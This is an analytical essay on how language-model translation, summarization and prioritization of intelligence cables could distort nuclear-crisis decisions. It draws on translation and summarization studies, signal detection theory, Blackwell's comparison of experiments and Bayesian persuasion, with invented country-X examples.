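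Kazuo Kawai, who had edited an English-language newspaper in wartime Tokyo, argued in 1950 that the cabinet had only meant to wait. The cabinet was then hoping that the Soviet Union would help negotiate an end to the war. Popular retellings have turned this into a story in which a mistranslation led to the destruction of a city.

Historians have good reasons to doubt that version. By most accounts Suzuki also dismissed the declaration as a rehash of earlier Allied demands and said that Japan would fight on, which makes "no comment" a generous translation. The order to drop the bomb was dated 25 July, the day before the declaration, and called for an attack as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, in which the foreign minister refused unconditional surrender, so Washington wasn't depending on a newspaper's wording.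 A more careful translation might have led somebody to ask Tokyo what it meant, but it probably would not have stopped the bombing.

The story is better evidence of how ambiguity gets lost. Suzuki's word had several meanings, the news agency's English had fewer, and the newspapers' "rejected" had one. An American who read only the newspapers could not have known that the original word was ambiguous.

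### Hedges and threats in machine translation

If you ask a current language model what *mokusatsu* means, it will probably give you all of these meanings and the history. It may not do so if it is told only to translate. Software that uses a model for translation often tells it to return only the translated text. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests translation partly through a diplomacy game between English- and German-speaking AI agents, and its translation prompt forbids notes and explanations. That is sensible in a test, where stray comments would get in the way, but in an intelligence office the same instruction would prevent the model from reporting that a phrase has two meanings.

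One German output reproduced in that study reads "Die Wartung des Kanal-DMZ". The player was presumably talking about a promise between two powers to maintain a demilitarized zone in the English Channel, but *Wartung* means servicing a machine. A German reader would notice this error. Errors that produce a plausible sentence are more dangerous, and there are many chances to make them when translating politicians' hedges.

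*PolERo* (2026) examines how politicians evade questions in Romanian. Software has to sort answers into three broad classes of clarity and, in a harder task, identify which of nine kinds of reply or evasion the politician used. Training on machine-translated text helped some classifiers somewhat with the broad classes but little with the nine. The researchers conclude that translation preserved enough literal content to tell clear answers from unclear ones, but distorted the cues that separate one kind of ambivalent answer from another. The ambivalent categories were also the hardest for models given untranslated answers.

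*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the loss using speeches in the European Parliament. OpenAI's model GPT-4o predicted from a speech whether the speaker would vote for or against a proposal. The table gives its accuracy on the original speeches and on three machine translations.

| Version of the speech | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original language | 84.2% |
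| Translated by GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| Translated by Google | 76.4% |
| Translated by T5, an older model | 75.8% |

Even with the best translation, the share of wrong predictions rose from about 16% to 22%. Performance fell further on votes against than on votes for, which suggests that opposition was easier to lose in translation than support. This is plausible because parliamentary opposition is often polite. But some of the drop may have nothing to do with wording. A speech in Hungarian was probably given by a Hungarian, which helps the model predict the vote, and even a perfect translation into English would remove that clue. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones translate better.

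Both studies tested machine readers, and neither tested threats between nuclear states. They are still relevant because deterrence relies on the kind of sentence that the software had trouble with. For example, "We will respond by all necessary means" deliberately leaves unclear whether nuclear weapons would be used. Translating "by all necessary means" as "with all our forces" makes the threat more specific than its author chose to make it, while "appropriately" almost removes the threat.

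Some threats also depend on knowledge that isn't in the sentence. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that to handle political language, models need to understand genre and how a local political culture uses its terms, as well as translate. For example, China's *People's Daily* published a phrase usually translated as "don't say we didn't warn you" before the border war with India in 1962 and before the war with Vietnam in 1979. In English it sounds like a parent talking to a child. A China specialist knows this history and knows that Chinese media have since used the phrase in trade disputes that led to no fighting, but an accurate translation can leave out both facts.

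The language a model works in may also matter. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) reports that models' readiness to make diplomatic concessions or threaten force varied with the language they were using. The study tested negotiation, not translation, so it doesn't show that a model would make a cable's wording harsher when translating it. It does give an office reason to check whether a model answers questions about the same crisis differently in English and Russian.

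### Showing the original and the alternatives

Part of this is easy to fix. A translation tool could print the original beside the English and list the alternatives wherever a phrase has more than one reasonable meaning. Suzuki's sentence would then appear as "the government will withhold comment on / ignore / treat with contempt the declaration". An official who knows no Japanese could see that the reply might not be a refusal, and could give the original to a linguist with a precise question. The linguist would have to check one word instead of the whole speech, which could determine whether the translation gets checked at all in a crisis.

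Alternative translations would not have helped with "don't say we didn't warn you", because the English is accurate and only the phrase's history is missing. Explaining that history takes a specialist, or at least a note. Alternatives would also not help if the tool offered them everywhere, because almost any sentence can be translated in several ways, and an official faced with four versions of every line will soon read only the first. So the model has to pick out the phrases where the difference could matter to the reader, which requires some idea of what the crisis is about.

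The same approach would improve search. Alongside its three results, the tool could show the date of each, the passages ranked just below them, how many passages it had searched and which databases it could not reach. In the country X example, showing the next two results for each request would have revealed the fuel trucks. Both lists would still have missed the offer of talks. To find it, a person or program would have had to ask whether X was looking for a way out of the crisis.

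## Summarization: what is dropped, reordered and made more certain

After cables have been found and translated into English, an adviser may still have forty of them and time to read only one page, so a summary has to leave out nearly everything. American military and intelligence staff have been trying language models for this work since at least 2024. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes a prototype from a US Pacific Air Forces team that summarized incoming mission reports for commanders, a job that took several people weeks by hand. It also describes Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public sources for thousands of analysts. The article warns that invented content in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if it informs senior officials. A summary can also mislead them even if every statement in it is true.

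### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Older software mostly produced extractive summaries. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) explains that such programs pick out the important sentences or phrases and join them together. A language model normally produces a generated summary, made of new sentences.

A program that summarizes by extracting sentences chooses which ones to keep and what order to put them in. A model that writes its own sentences also chooses the wording. It can write that an adversary's missile trucks "arrived" or that they "massed", which suggest different intentions. It can keep a source's "possibly" or drop it. It can also combine two reports into a claim that appears in neither. For example, "X moved its launchers after the talks failed" suggests that the failure caused the move, even if the reports establish only the order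 of events.

Extracts are easier to check because a reader can search the sources for the same words. But extracts, like search results, can separate a statement from its context.

### Six reports, two accurate summaries

In this invented example, six reports about country X reach an adviser's office on the same morning.

| Report | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Satellite image | Eleven launchers have left the northern brigade's barracks. They are in woods 40 km from the border, no closer to it than the barracks. |
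| 2. Embassy cable | In March X announced a brigade exercise for this week. Six launchers took part last year. |
| 3. Intercepted order | The brigade is to be ready to fire by Friday. The order for last year's exercise had the same wording. |
| 4. Warning satellite | An infrared sensor registered a flash near the launchers at 02:10. The sensor has had a fault since Monday and has given two false alarms. |
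| 5. Joint assessment by the intelligence agencies | The brigade is probably carrying out its announced exercise. We cannot rule out preparations for a strike. |
| 6. Dissent by one agency | We disagree with the joint assessment. The brigade's warhead store is empty. It was full during last year's exercise. |

Here is an alarming summary of them, in 41 words:

> X has deployed eleven missile launchers 40 km from the border, nearly twice last year's number, with orders to be ready to fire by Friday. A satellite sensor registered a flash nearby. One agency warns that a warhead store is empty.

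And here is a calm one of the same length:

> In March, X announced a brigade exercise for this week. Eleven launchers have left barracks under orders that repeat last year's wording. Intelligence agencies judge that this is probably an exercise, though one dissents. A faulty sensor has given false alarms.

Every statement in both summaries comes from the reports, and neither summary recommends anything. But an official who read only the first might want to discuss dispersing the bombers, while one who read only the second might go back to other work. The table marks the choices that led to this difference.

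| Choice | Alarming summary | Calm summary |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The launchers | The announcement in March |
| Verb for the movement | "Deployed", with X as the subject | "Left barracks" |
| Location | 40 km from the border, without the fact that the barracks are as close | Omitted |
| Number of launchers | Eleven, compared with last year | Eleven, with no comparison |
| The order | Its content | Its resemblance to last year's |
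| The sensor | The flash without the fault | The fault without the flash |
| Joint assessment | Omitted | "Probably" an exercise, without the caveat about a strike |
| Dissent | The evidence, without the majority it disagrees with | The disagreement, without the evidence |

The sensor report probably matters most. Reported alone, the flash looks like a sign of a launch and the fault looks like a maintenance problem. The comparison with last year is misleading in a less obvious way, because it uses the embassy cable's figure of six launchers but leaves out the exercise they were taking part in.

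The following summary is about as frightening as the first, even though all four of its sentences are copied word for word from the reports: "Eleven launchers have left the northern brigade's barracks. The brigade is to be ready to fire by Friday. An infrared sensor registered a flash near the launchers at 02:10. The brigade's warhead store is empty."

The word limit is only partly to blame, since a fairer summary fits into 38 words:

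> The agencies judge that X's launcher movements are probably the exercise it announced in March. One agency disagrees, because the brigade's warhead store is empty and was full last year. Eleven launchers are out, compared with six last year.

Whoever wrote the summary had to decide that the empty store matters more than the order to be ready by Friday, and an officer who took the order seriously would object.

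### Invented facts and missing figures

Recent models still make factual errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from very long documents to European legislation. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but those by GPT and Claude more coherent. Human summaries also scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.13, when four automatic methods split each summary into claims and checked them against outside sources. The models erred more often in claims that required reasoning or synthesis, which is worrying for a summary of conflicting cables.

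The closest test to crisis reporting concerns natural disasters. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek models write situation reports from social media posts about five disasters, then compared 261 of these with 121 reports by humanitarian organizations. Kumar scored each report on whether it covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, access and food. On one cyclone, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821, a difference well within chance. (Other AI judges put the professionals slightly ahead.)

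A report could cover the expected topics and still omit most of the official figures. In the three main disasters, the models' reports reproduced only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Between 85% and 90% of the figures the models did give matched a number in the posts, so they had not invented most of them. Most of the official figures were missing from the posts, so no summary of the posts could have been complete. The models' reports were also less likely than the official ones to give a date and an issuing authority. In a nuclear crisis, a summary with something under every heading could look finished even if the best intelligence was in a database that the model could not reach.

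Few tests use text closer to government work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at the research organization RAND. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report, standard models were 48% to 54% accurate on nuanced policy claims. The benchmark measures reading more than summarizing. RAND recommends extending it to claims that span several documents, where a crisis summary is most likely to go wrong.

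*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for intelligence drawn from public sources, sets a higher standard than factual accuracy. A verified intelligence product should include a source for every claim, calibrated confidence levels and any disagreement between sources, and an analyst should review it. The review found no paper demonstrating a language model system that fully met this standard. Neither 41-word summary of country X would meet it either.

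### How doubt disappears

A summary can also turn a narrow finding into a broad one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models, and coded three ways a model might broaden a conclusion. It might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present. Or it might turn a description into advice, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (a form of psychotherapy) becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

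Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of at least one of these kinds. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 did, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For the three worst models, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the originals, depending on the texts and the prompt. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in models' summaries of medical articles than in summaries experts wrote for doctors.

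The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and setting a model's temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier. The measure is also strict, because the present tense is often harmless in a medical summary. It can do more harm in an intelligence summary, where changing "the brigade moved at night" to "the brigade moves at night" turns a report of one event into a description of a habit that planners might rely on.

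The third kind of change is a problem for the proposed rule, because a model told only to summarize would end up recommending what to do. However, the most frequent change was the loss of a quantity, which a check for advice in the output would miss.

Summaries seem especially likely to lose spoken doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after summarization. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges and somewhat more formal ones, but not enough to make up for the loss. Intelligence services have plenty of conversational material, such as intercepted phone calls and interviews with defectors, and a summary could easily turn "I think so, but I wasn't there" into "a source reported".

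Summaries can also lose disagreements between sources. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement* notes that models may amplify majority opinions and drift towards a consensus that the sources do not support. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tested this with Romanian and Turkish accounts of a night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When they told a model only to "summarize these sources", it often chose one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. A second model scored the results at 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality and 0.60 for preserving the conflict. Telling the model to attribute each claim and leave the dispute unresolved raised both scores to 1.00. Asking it to write like a peer-reviewed historian raised them almost as much, to 0.97 and 1.00.

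This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to permit summaries, because the remedy is only one sentence long. But it comes from a single battle, and the best-scoring prompt asked for almost exactly what the second model was scoring.

### Position, tone and the reader

The order in which a model receives documents can affect how it uses them. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries of long inputs were less faithful to the documents in the middle. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, which still followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did. If a search program returns cables in order of similarity to the question, a loaded question could therefore influence the summary through both the choice of cables and their order.

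In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarize news interviews and product reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 26% of cases on average. In 10% of cases, the summary was markedly more similar to the beginning of the text than to the middle.

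These rates need careful interpretation. An earlier version of the study breaks down the changes in 1,000 news interviews, and complete reversals occurred in less than 1% for every model. The models changed 7% to 9% of interviews from neutral to negative and 9% to 13% from negative to neutral, so they were not consistently alarmist. A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that a single label is too crude for a text that mixes praise and criticism. A good summary might well also stay close to the beginning of an interview if the news was there.

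In the same study, 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap exaggerates the effect of a typical summary. The result is still decent evidence that readers do not correct for a change of tone they can't see.

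The summaries in that experiment had changed the message of the reviews, whereas those in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) were factually accurate. The 1,912 American participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, in summaries either from Wikipedia or by GPT-4o. They then answered questions about related political issues, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. It was 3.67 when the researchers had the model frame the events in a liberal way, and 3.36 with a conservative framing.

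This is the best evidence here that an accurate text can move opinion through framing alone, though the default summaries had only a small effect. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the experiment can't show which of the two texts was slanted. A shift of a tenth of a point would seldom change a decision. Such shifts might add up if one model summarized every cable about X for months, but the experiment didn't test this, since each participant read only two summaries. The liberal framing had a larger effect, which suggests that who writes the model's instructions may matter more than the model's own leanings.

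### Whether better models would help

Better models should make fewer errors of fact, because developers can compare a false statement with its source and train against it. Developers have no similar reference for correcting slanted selection. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had experts in several fields rate how important it was for a summary to answer particular questions. The correlation between experts ranged from 0.60 for meeting transcripts, where they largely agreed, to 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers. If specialists can't agree on what a summary of a physics paper should contain, they are unlikely to agree on what to include from the six reports about X.

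The evidence so far does not show that newer models summarize more faithfully. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. Alessa and colleagues added two newer open models, which changed the tone of 42% and 46% of news interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the models they had tested first. Both were fairly small, so this may not hold for the strongest models. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis. Those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. In a headquarters, that pressure could be as mild as a request to "summarize the evidence that X is preparing a strike".

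Still, many of the shifts are minor. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared interviews about people's lives with models' summaries of them and found systematic changes of theme, but concluded that the differences were often small enough that some models were still usable. Such differences may be acceptable to a social scientist with hundreds of interviews, but they are less acceptable to an adviser with one page about X.

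### People also slant their summaries

Human staff also compress and slant information, and intelligence services have struggled with this. Groves's 1945 memo to Truman, for example, took the use of the bomb for granted. The people who wrote the human summaries in these studies mostly had expertise and time. An officer condensing cables at three in the morning, under a commander with strong views, might do worse than a model.

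A model also has an advantage over the officer because staff can save the sources and instructions and run it again, while the officer would remember the first summary when writing a second.

Rerunning a summary is a weak check, because a second run or a second model could repeat the same slant and look like confirmation. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience* had 13 models summarize the same documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words and treated the information kept in the shortest summaries as each model's priorities. These priorities were almost identical from one run to the next, with correlations of at least 0.96, and broadly similar across different companies' models, but they matched human ratings only weakly. Asking a model which information is important doesn't help much either, because the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with what they kept.

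To expose a slant, staff would have to change something between runs, such as the order of the reports or the wording of the request. They could also ask for the most alarming accurate summary and the calmest accurate one, and give the adviser both. Both methods are much easier with a model than with an officer, which is probably the best argument for letting models write the summaries.

Comparing a summary with its sources is harder to arrange. A careful reader of six reports would notice the missing sensor fault in a minute, but finding out what a summary of forty cables has left out means reading all forty, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing list how to verify that models' summaries are objective and traceable as an open research question.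 Readers may also not feel the need to check. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

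## Prioritization: why choosing what to show requires a view of what matters

An adviser who can't read forty cables may want to know which ones to read first rather than get a summary. Prioritization means deciding which items people see first, which are marked urgent and which nobody sees. A model can't sensibly mark a cable urgent without some standard for how much evidence is enough, and that standard depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be. The proposed rule doesn't mention prioritization, which looks even more clerical than summarizing because the model writes almost nothing.

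Missile-warning software already applies such standards. According to Saltini and colleagues, it classifies and escalates initial alerts by preset thresholds, and the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, which could help operators focus on credible threats. A language model that marks cables urgent would do a similar job with text, but possibly with a threshold that nobody chose.

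### How much evidence a flag requires

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, provides a way to calculate the threshold. Suppose that a report about country X has just arrived, and let p be the probability, before anyone reads it, that X is preparing an attack. The strength of the report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, L:

L = P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack)

If L is 50, the report is 50 times more likely to arrive when X is preparing an attack than when it is not. Before the report, the odds of an attack are p / (1 − p). By Bayes's rule, the odds afterwards are L times as high.

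There are two possible mistakes. A false alarm is a flag when there is no attack, and a miss is an unflagged report when there is one. Flagging is the better choice if the odds of an attack, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the condition is:

L > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give a more general formula, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). It includes the benefits of correct decisions, while the version above includes only the harm from errors.

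Suppose that p is 0.001. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 999. If a miss is 100 times worse, the threshold is about 10. A report with a likelihood ratio of 50 therefore goes to the top of the pile only in the second case. The evidence about X is the same in both cases, and the only thing that changes is someone's opinion of how bad it would be to miss an attack.

The table gives rounded thresholds for more combinations.

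| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Threshold if p = 0.001 | Threshold if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 999 | 99 |
| 10 times worse | 100 | 10 |
| 100 times worse | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 times worse | 1 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 1, the model should flag every report that points even slightly towards an attack. At 0.1, it should also flag many reports that point away from one, so flagging does little to separate the reports. Treating a missed nuclear attack as infinitely bad would mean flagging everything. Choosing a column also takes judgement, because there have been too few nuclear crises to measure p.

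Even a report with a likelihood ratio of 50 can leave an attack unlikely. Imagine 100,000 mornings, on 100 of which X is preparing an attack. The report arrives on half of those 100 mornings and on 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 50 correct reports and 999 false alarms. The report therefore raises the probability of an attack only to 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. The "urgent" flag may still be justified, since a 4.8% chance of a nuclear attack deserves attention. But an officer who takes it to mean that an attack is more likely than not would overestimate the probability at least tenfold.

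A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%, which helps to explain why the warning system requires two kinds of sensor. Independence is harder to ensure with text. Two embassies may have heard a rumour from the same journalist, in which case the second cable adds almost nothing. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. A model that ranks cables would have to detect the common origin, which may not appear in the cables.

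### Who sets the threshold

A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to choose between risking more misses and risking more false alarms. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If radiologists follow up whenever the probability of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they read the X-rays equally well but lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 of every 100 cancers and alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women.

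Predictions about people raise the same problem. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, published a report on algorithms that help to decide which air passengers get extra screening. The centre notes that the scores of dangerous and harmless passengers will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so officials need a threshold. The overlap could be greater when predicting a foreign leader's intentions. If the leader of X hasn't yet decided whether to attack, even a perfect reading of the cables can't show whether an attack will happen.

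Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) argue in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that optimality should be described only relative to a particular outcome, never in absolute terms. A supplier that calls its filter's threshold optimal would therefore need to say which outcome it is optimal for. This is especially important for rare events. If the probability p of an event is 0.001, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, yet it misses every event.

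The harm from a false alarm also depends on who receives it. A desk officer who checks a harmless report loses ten minutes. A president with ten minutes to decide might respond to the same report by starting a nuclear war, which could be as bad as missing a real attack. So a sensible system would show some reports to the officer but not to the president, even though the probability of an attack is the same whoever reads them. Whoever sets the threshold for showing a report has to consider what the reader might do next.

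A language model told to "flag anything urgent" receives neither a value for p nor the costs of the two mistakes, but its flags still imply a trade-off between them. If p is 0.001 and the model flags reports with likelihood ratios above 10, its threshold implies that a miss is about 100 times worse than a false alarm. That ratio may vary from one cable to the next, since nothing in the instruction fixes it. Swets and colleagues describe a similar fault in some older statistical programs, which gave only a yes-or-no answer based on an "often unexplained" threshold.

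One remedy is for the model to estimate how strongly each report points to an attack, and for a named official to set the cut-off and change it as the crisis develops. The official would then decide the trade-off, on record, although the model's estimates would need testing. But a score for "signs of an attack" measures only those signs, so an offer of talks from X could go unread, as it did in the two searches.

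### What a summary can safely leave out

If some information were unimportant for every purpose, a model could leave it out without making these judgements. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information can replace another without loss. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called source P more informative than source Q if, for every possible decision, a person can achieve with P any results they could achieve with Q.

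This definition is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention decisions, so checking it doesn't require going through endless possible decisions. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, explains that P is more informative than Q exactly when Q is a "garbled" version of P. This means that someone who saw only P's message, and knew nothing else about the true situation, could produce a message with the same statistical pattern as Q's, perhaps by adding random noise. If P and Q are tables giving the probability of each message in each situation, then PM = Q for some table of garbling probabilities, M. Blackwell proved the full equivalence for two possible situations in 1951, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended later work by others to sources with any number of possible messages.

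A summary written only from the cables adds no information to them, so it can't be more useful than the cables to a reader with unlimited time and skill. A summary that adds history from the model's training might be, but then the model is doing more than summarizing. Two summaries of the same cables are harder to compare, because often neither could be written from the other alone. In that case, each is more useful than the other for some decision.

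Suppose X may or may not be preparing an attack, and its leader may or may not want talks. All four combinations are equally likely, and the cables contain the answers to both questions. An American official has to decide whether to disperse the bombers, which is right only if an attack is coming, and whether to send an envoy, which is right only if the leader wants talks.

| What the official reads | Correct about the bombers | Correct about the envoy |
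|---|---|---|
| All the cables | 100% | 100% |
| A summary of troop movements | 100% | 50% |
| A summary of diplomatic contacts | 50% | 100% |

Each summary is as good as the full file for one decision but no better than a coin toss for the other. If a model has room for only one summary, its choice depends on a guess about which decision the official faces. If the official names the decision, the model can safely leave out the other subject. But the options the official already has in mind then determine what the summary contains, so someone who has read only about troop movements may never think of sending an envoy.

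The same problem can arise within a single subject. Suppose a model writes "attack unlikely" whenever it puts the probability below 50%. A president who would act only at 50% or above can use this as well as the exact figure, but a commander who would disperse the bombers at 5% needs more detail, because the phrase covers both 1% and 40%. Blackwell's 1953 paper also introduced weaker comparisons that apply only to certain classes of decision problems. A headquarters might find a similar restriction more practical, such as a list of the decisions that every summary has to serve.

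### How accurate reports can double the number of alerts

In these examples nobody was trying to influence the official. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far one person can change another's action purely by choosing what information to provide. In its main example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible faces a perfectly rational judge. The same numbers apply equally well to a leader deciding whether to raise the nuclear alert level.

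The leader initially believes there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and will raise the alert if that probability reaches 50%. The staff want the alert raised whatever the truth is. They can't lie, but they can choose in advance which fact about X to report. Suppose they choose to report whether X's missile launchers have left their barracks. The launchers always leave when X is preparing to attack, but they also leave in 3/7 of safe cases, because of exercises. The staff report "danger" when the launchers are out and "calm" when they are not. The leader knows all of this, including what the staff want.

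Over 100 such crises, the reports would come out as follows.

| Report | Danger is real | X is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Calm" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the staff report "danger", the probability that the danger is real is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the leader raises the alert. This happens in 60 crises out of 100. A leader with full information would raise it in only 30, and a leader with no information would never raise it, because 30% is below the threshold. The staff have therefore doubled the number of alerts compared with full information, even though the launchers really were out of their barracks every time.

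No reporting policy could produce more than 60 alerts. The leader raises the alert only when the danger is at least 50% likely to be real, so at least half of all alerts must be for real dangers, and there are only 30 of those.

The leader gains nothing from the reports. With no information, the leader never raises the alert and is right in the 70 safe crises. With the staff's reports, the leader is right in the 30 dangerous crises and in the 40 calm ones, which is also 70. Full information would have made it 100. (The 50% threshold means that this leader considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad.)

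Staff who wanted to prevent alerts could do so even more easily, by reporting something about X that is equally common in dangerous and safe crises, such as the size of its defence budget. The leader's estimate would stay at 30% and the alert would stay low, even in the 30 crises where the danger was real.

### Turning a report into a recommendation

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that anything the staff can achieve with a reporting policy, they can achieve by recommending actions. The staff can replace every message that would lead the leader to raise the alert with "raise the alert", and every message that would lead the leader to wait with "wait". Raising the alert was the leader's best choice after each message that "raise the alert" replaced, so it is still the best choice for a leader who knows only that one of those messages would have come. The leader therefore follows the recommendation,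 and the alert goes up exactly as often as before, both in dangerous crises and in safe ones.

A fact can also replace a recommendation. If a rule forbids the staff to say "raise the alert", they can report that the launchers have left their barracks, as long as they have a fact that fits the same pattern. In theory, then, a ban on recommendations does not reduce how much a determined designer of reports can influence a rational leader.

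A briefing and a recommendation are equivalent only for the decision about the alert. Forty different briefings might all lead the leader to raise it, and the recommendation "raise the alert" would lead to the same decision. By Blackwell's result, the detail the recommendation leaves out could matter for some other decision, such as whether to send an envoy. This is a reason to prefer information to recommendations, but only if the information is more detailed than a single word like "danger".

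### What the argument assumes

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on a designer with an aim, but an office that installs a summarizer may only want to save time. The shifts of tone that researchers have measured in models' summaries went in both directions, which doesn't suggest a consistent purpose. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris allow for a metaphorical designer as well as a literal one. Even if nobody is trying to persuade the leader, imagining a designer can help identify which decisions some choice of information could produce. On this reading, 60 alerts is the most that selection alone could cause in the example, and an ordinary summary might cause far fewer. The result proves that information can influence a decision as advice does, but not that every summary has this effect.

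However, a designer doesn't need bad motives. In the next example, nobody can be certain whether X is about to attack, and the staff sort the evidence in each crisis by strength.

| Evidence | Crises | Danger is real in | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Mixed | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| None | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A leader who saw these three categories would raise the alert only in the 20 crises with strong evidence. Staff who sincerely believe that a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm would want it raised in the mixed cases too. They can get this without arguing for it by putting a single "urgent" label on both strong and mixed evidence. The label then covers 60 crises, of which 30 are dangerous, so the probability is again 50% and the leader raises the alert in all 60. An engineer could create the same label just to keep the screen simple. Using two labels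 would let the leader decide about the mixed cases.

Another assumption is that the staff can't hide or change a result once they know it. This is a strong assumption for a human aide, who can read a cable before choosing the wording. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where it is reasonable, such as drug trials whose design researchers must register in advance. A model with fixed instructions may also come close to meeting it, because somebody wrote those instructions before the reports arrived, although the office could still edit the output.

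*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a mixed case in which an interested party sometimes controls the report, and the reader can't tell when. Suppose a commander who wants the alert raised can replace one report in five, chosen at random, with "danger". The staff can still produce 60 alerts if they switch to an indicator that gives a false alarm in 2/7 of safe cases instead of 3/7. If the commander controls more than 3/7 of the reports, a rational leader stops believing "danger" and never raises the alert, even when the danger is real. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that weaker commitment never lets the staff gain more, so 60 remains the maximum.

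That maximum applies only to a leader who knows the reporting policy and calculates correctly. A leader who took every "danger" report at face value would raise the alert in all 100 crises if the staff always reported danger. Real officials are unlikely to know how often a given model writes "danger" when nothing is wrong, so they might trust it too much or ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

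The designer also has to know what the leader believed beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption by considering an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how likely guilt is. In the alert example, a small error about the leader's initial estimate would ruin the staff's plan. If that estimate is 20% instead of 30%, the report about the launchers raises it only to 37%, and the leader never acts. Staff who are unsure of the leader's views therefore have a reason to pick an indicator with fewer false alarms, which also makes their reports more useful to the leader.

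The leader can also look for other information. After a report of "danger", the leader in the example has no preference either way, so even a little more evidence would help, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note. If the leader could then order an independent check that gives the right answer 80% of the time, the leader would be right in 88 crises out of 100 instead of 70, unless the staff expected the check and changed their policy. For an adviser with a machine-written page, the check might be a phone call to an analyst who has read the cables.

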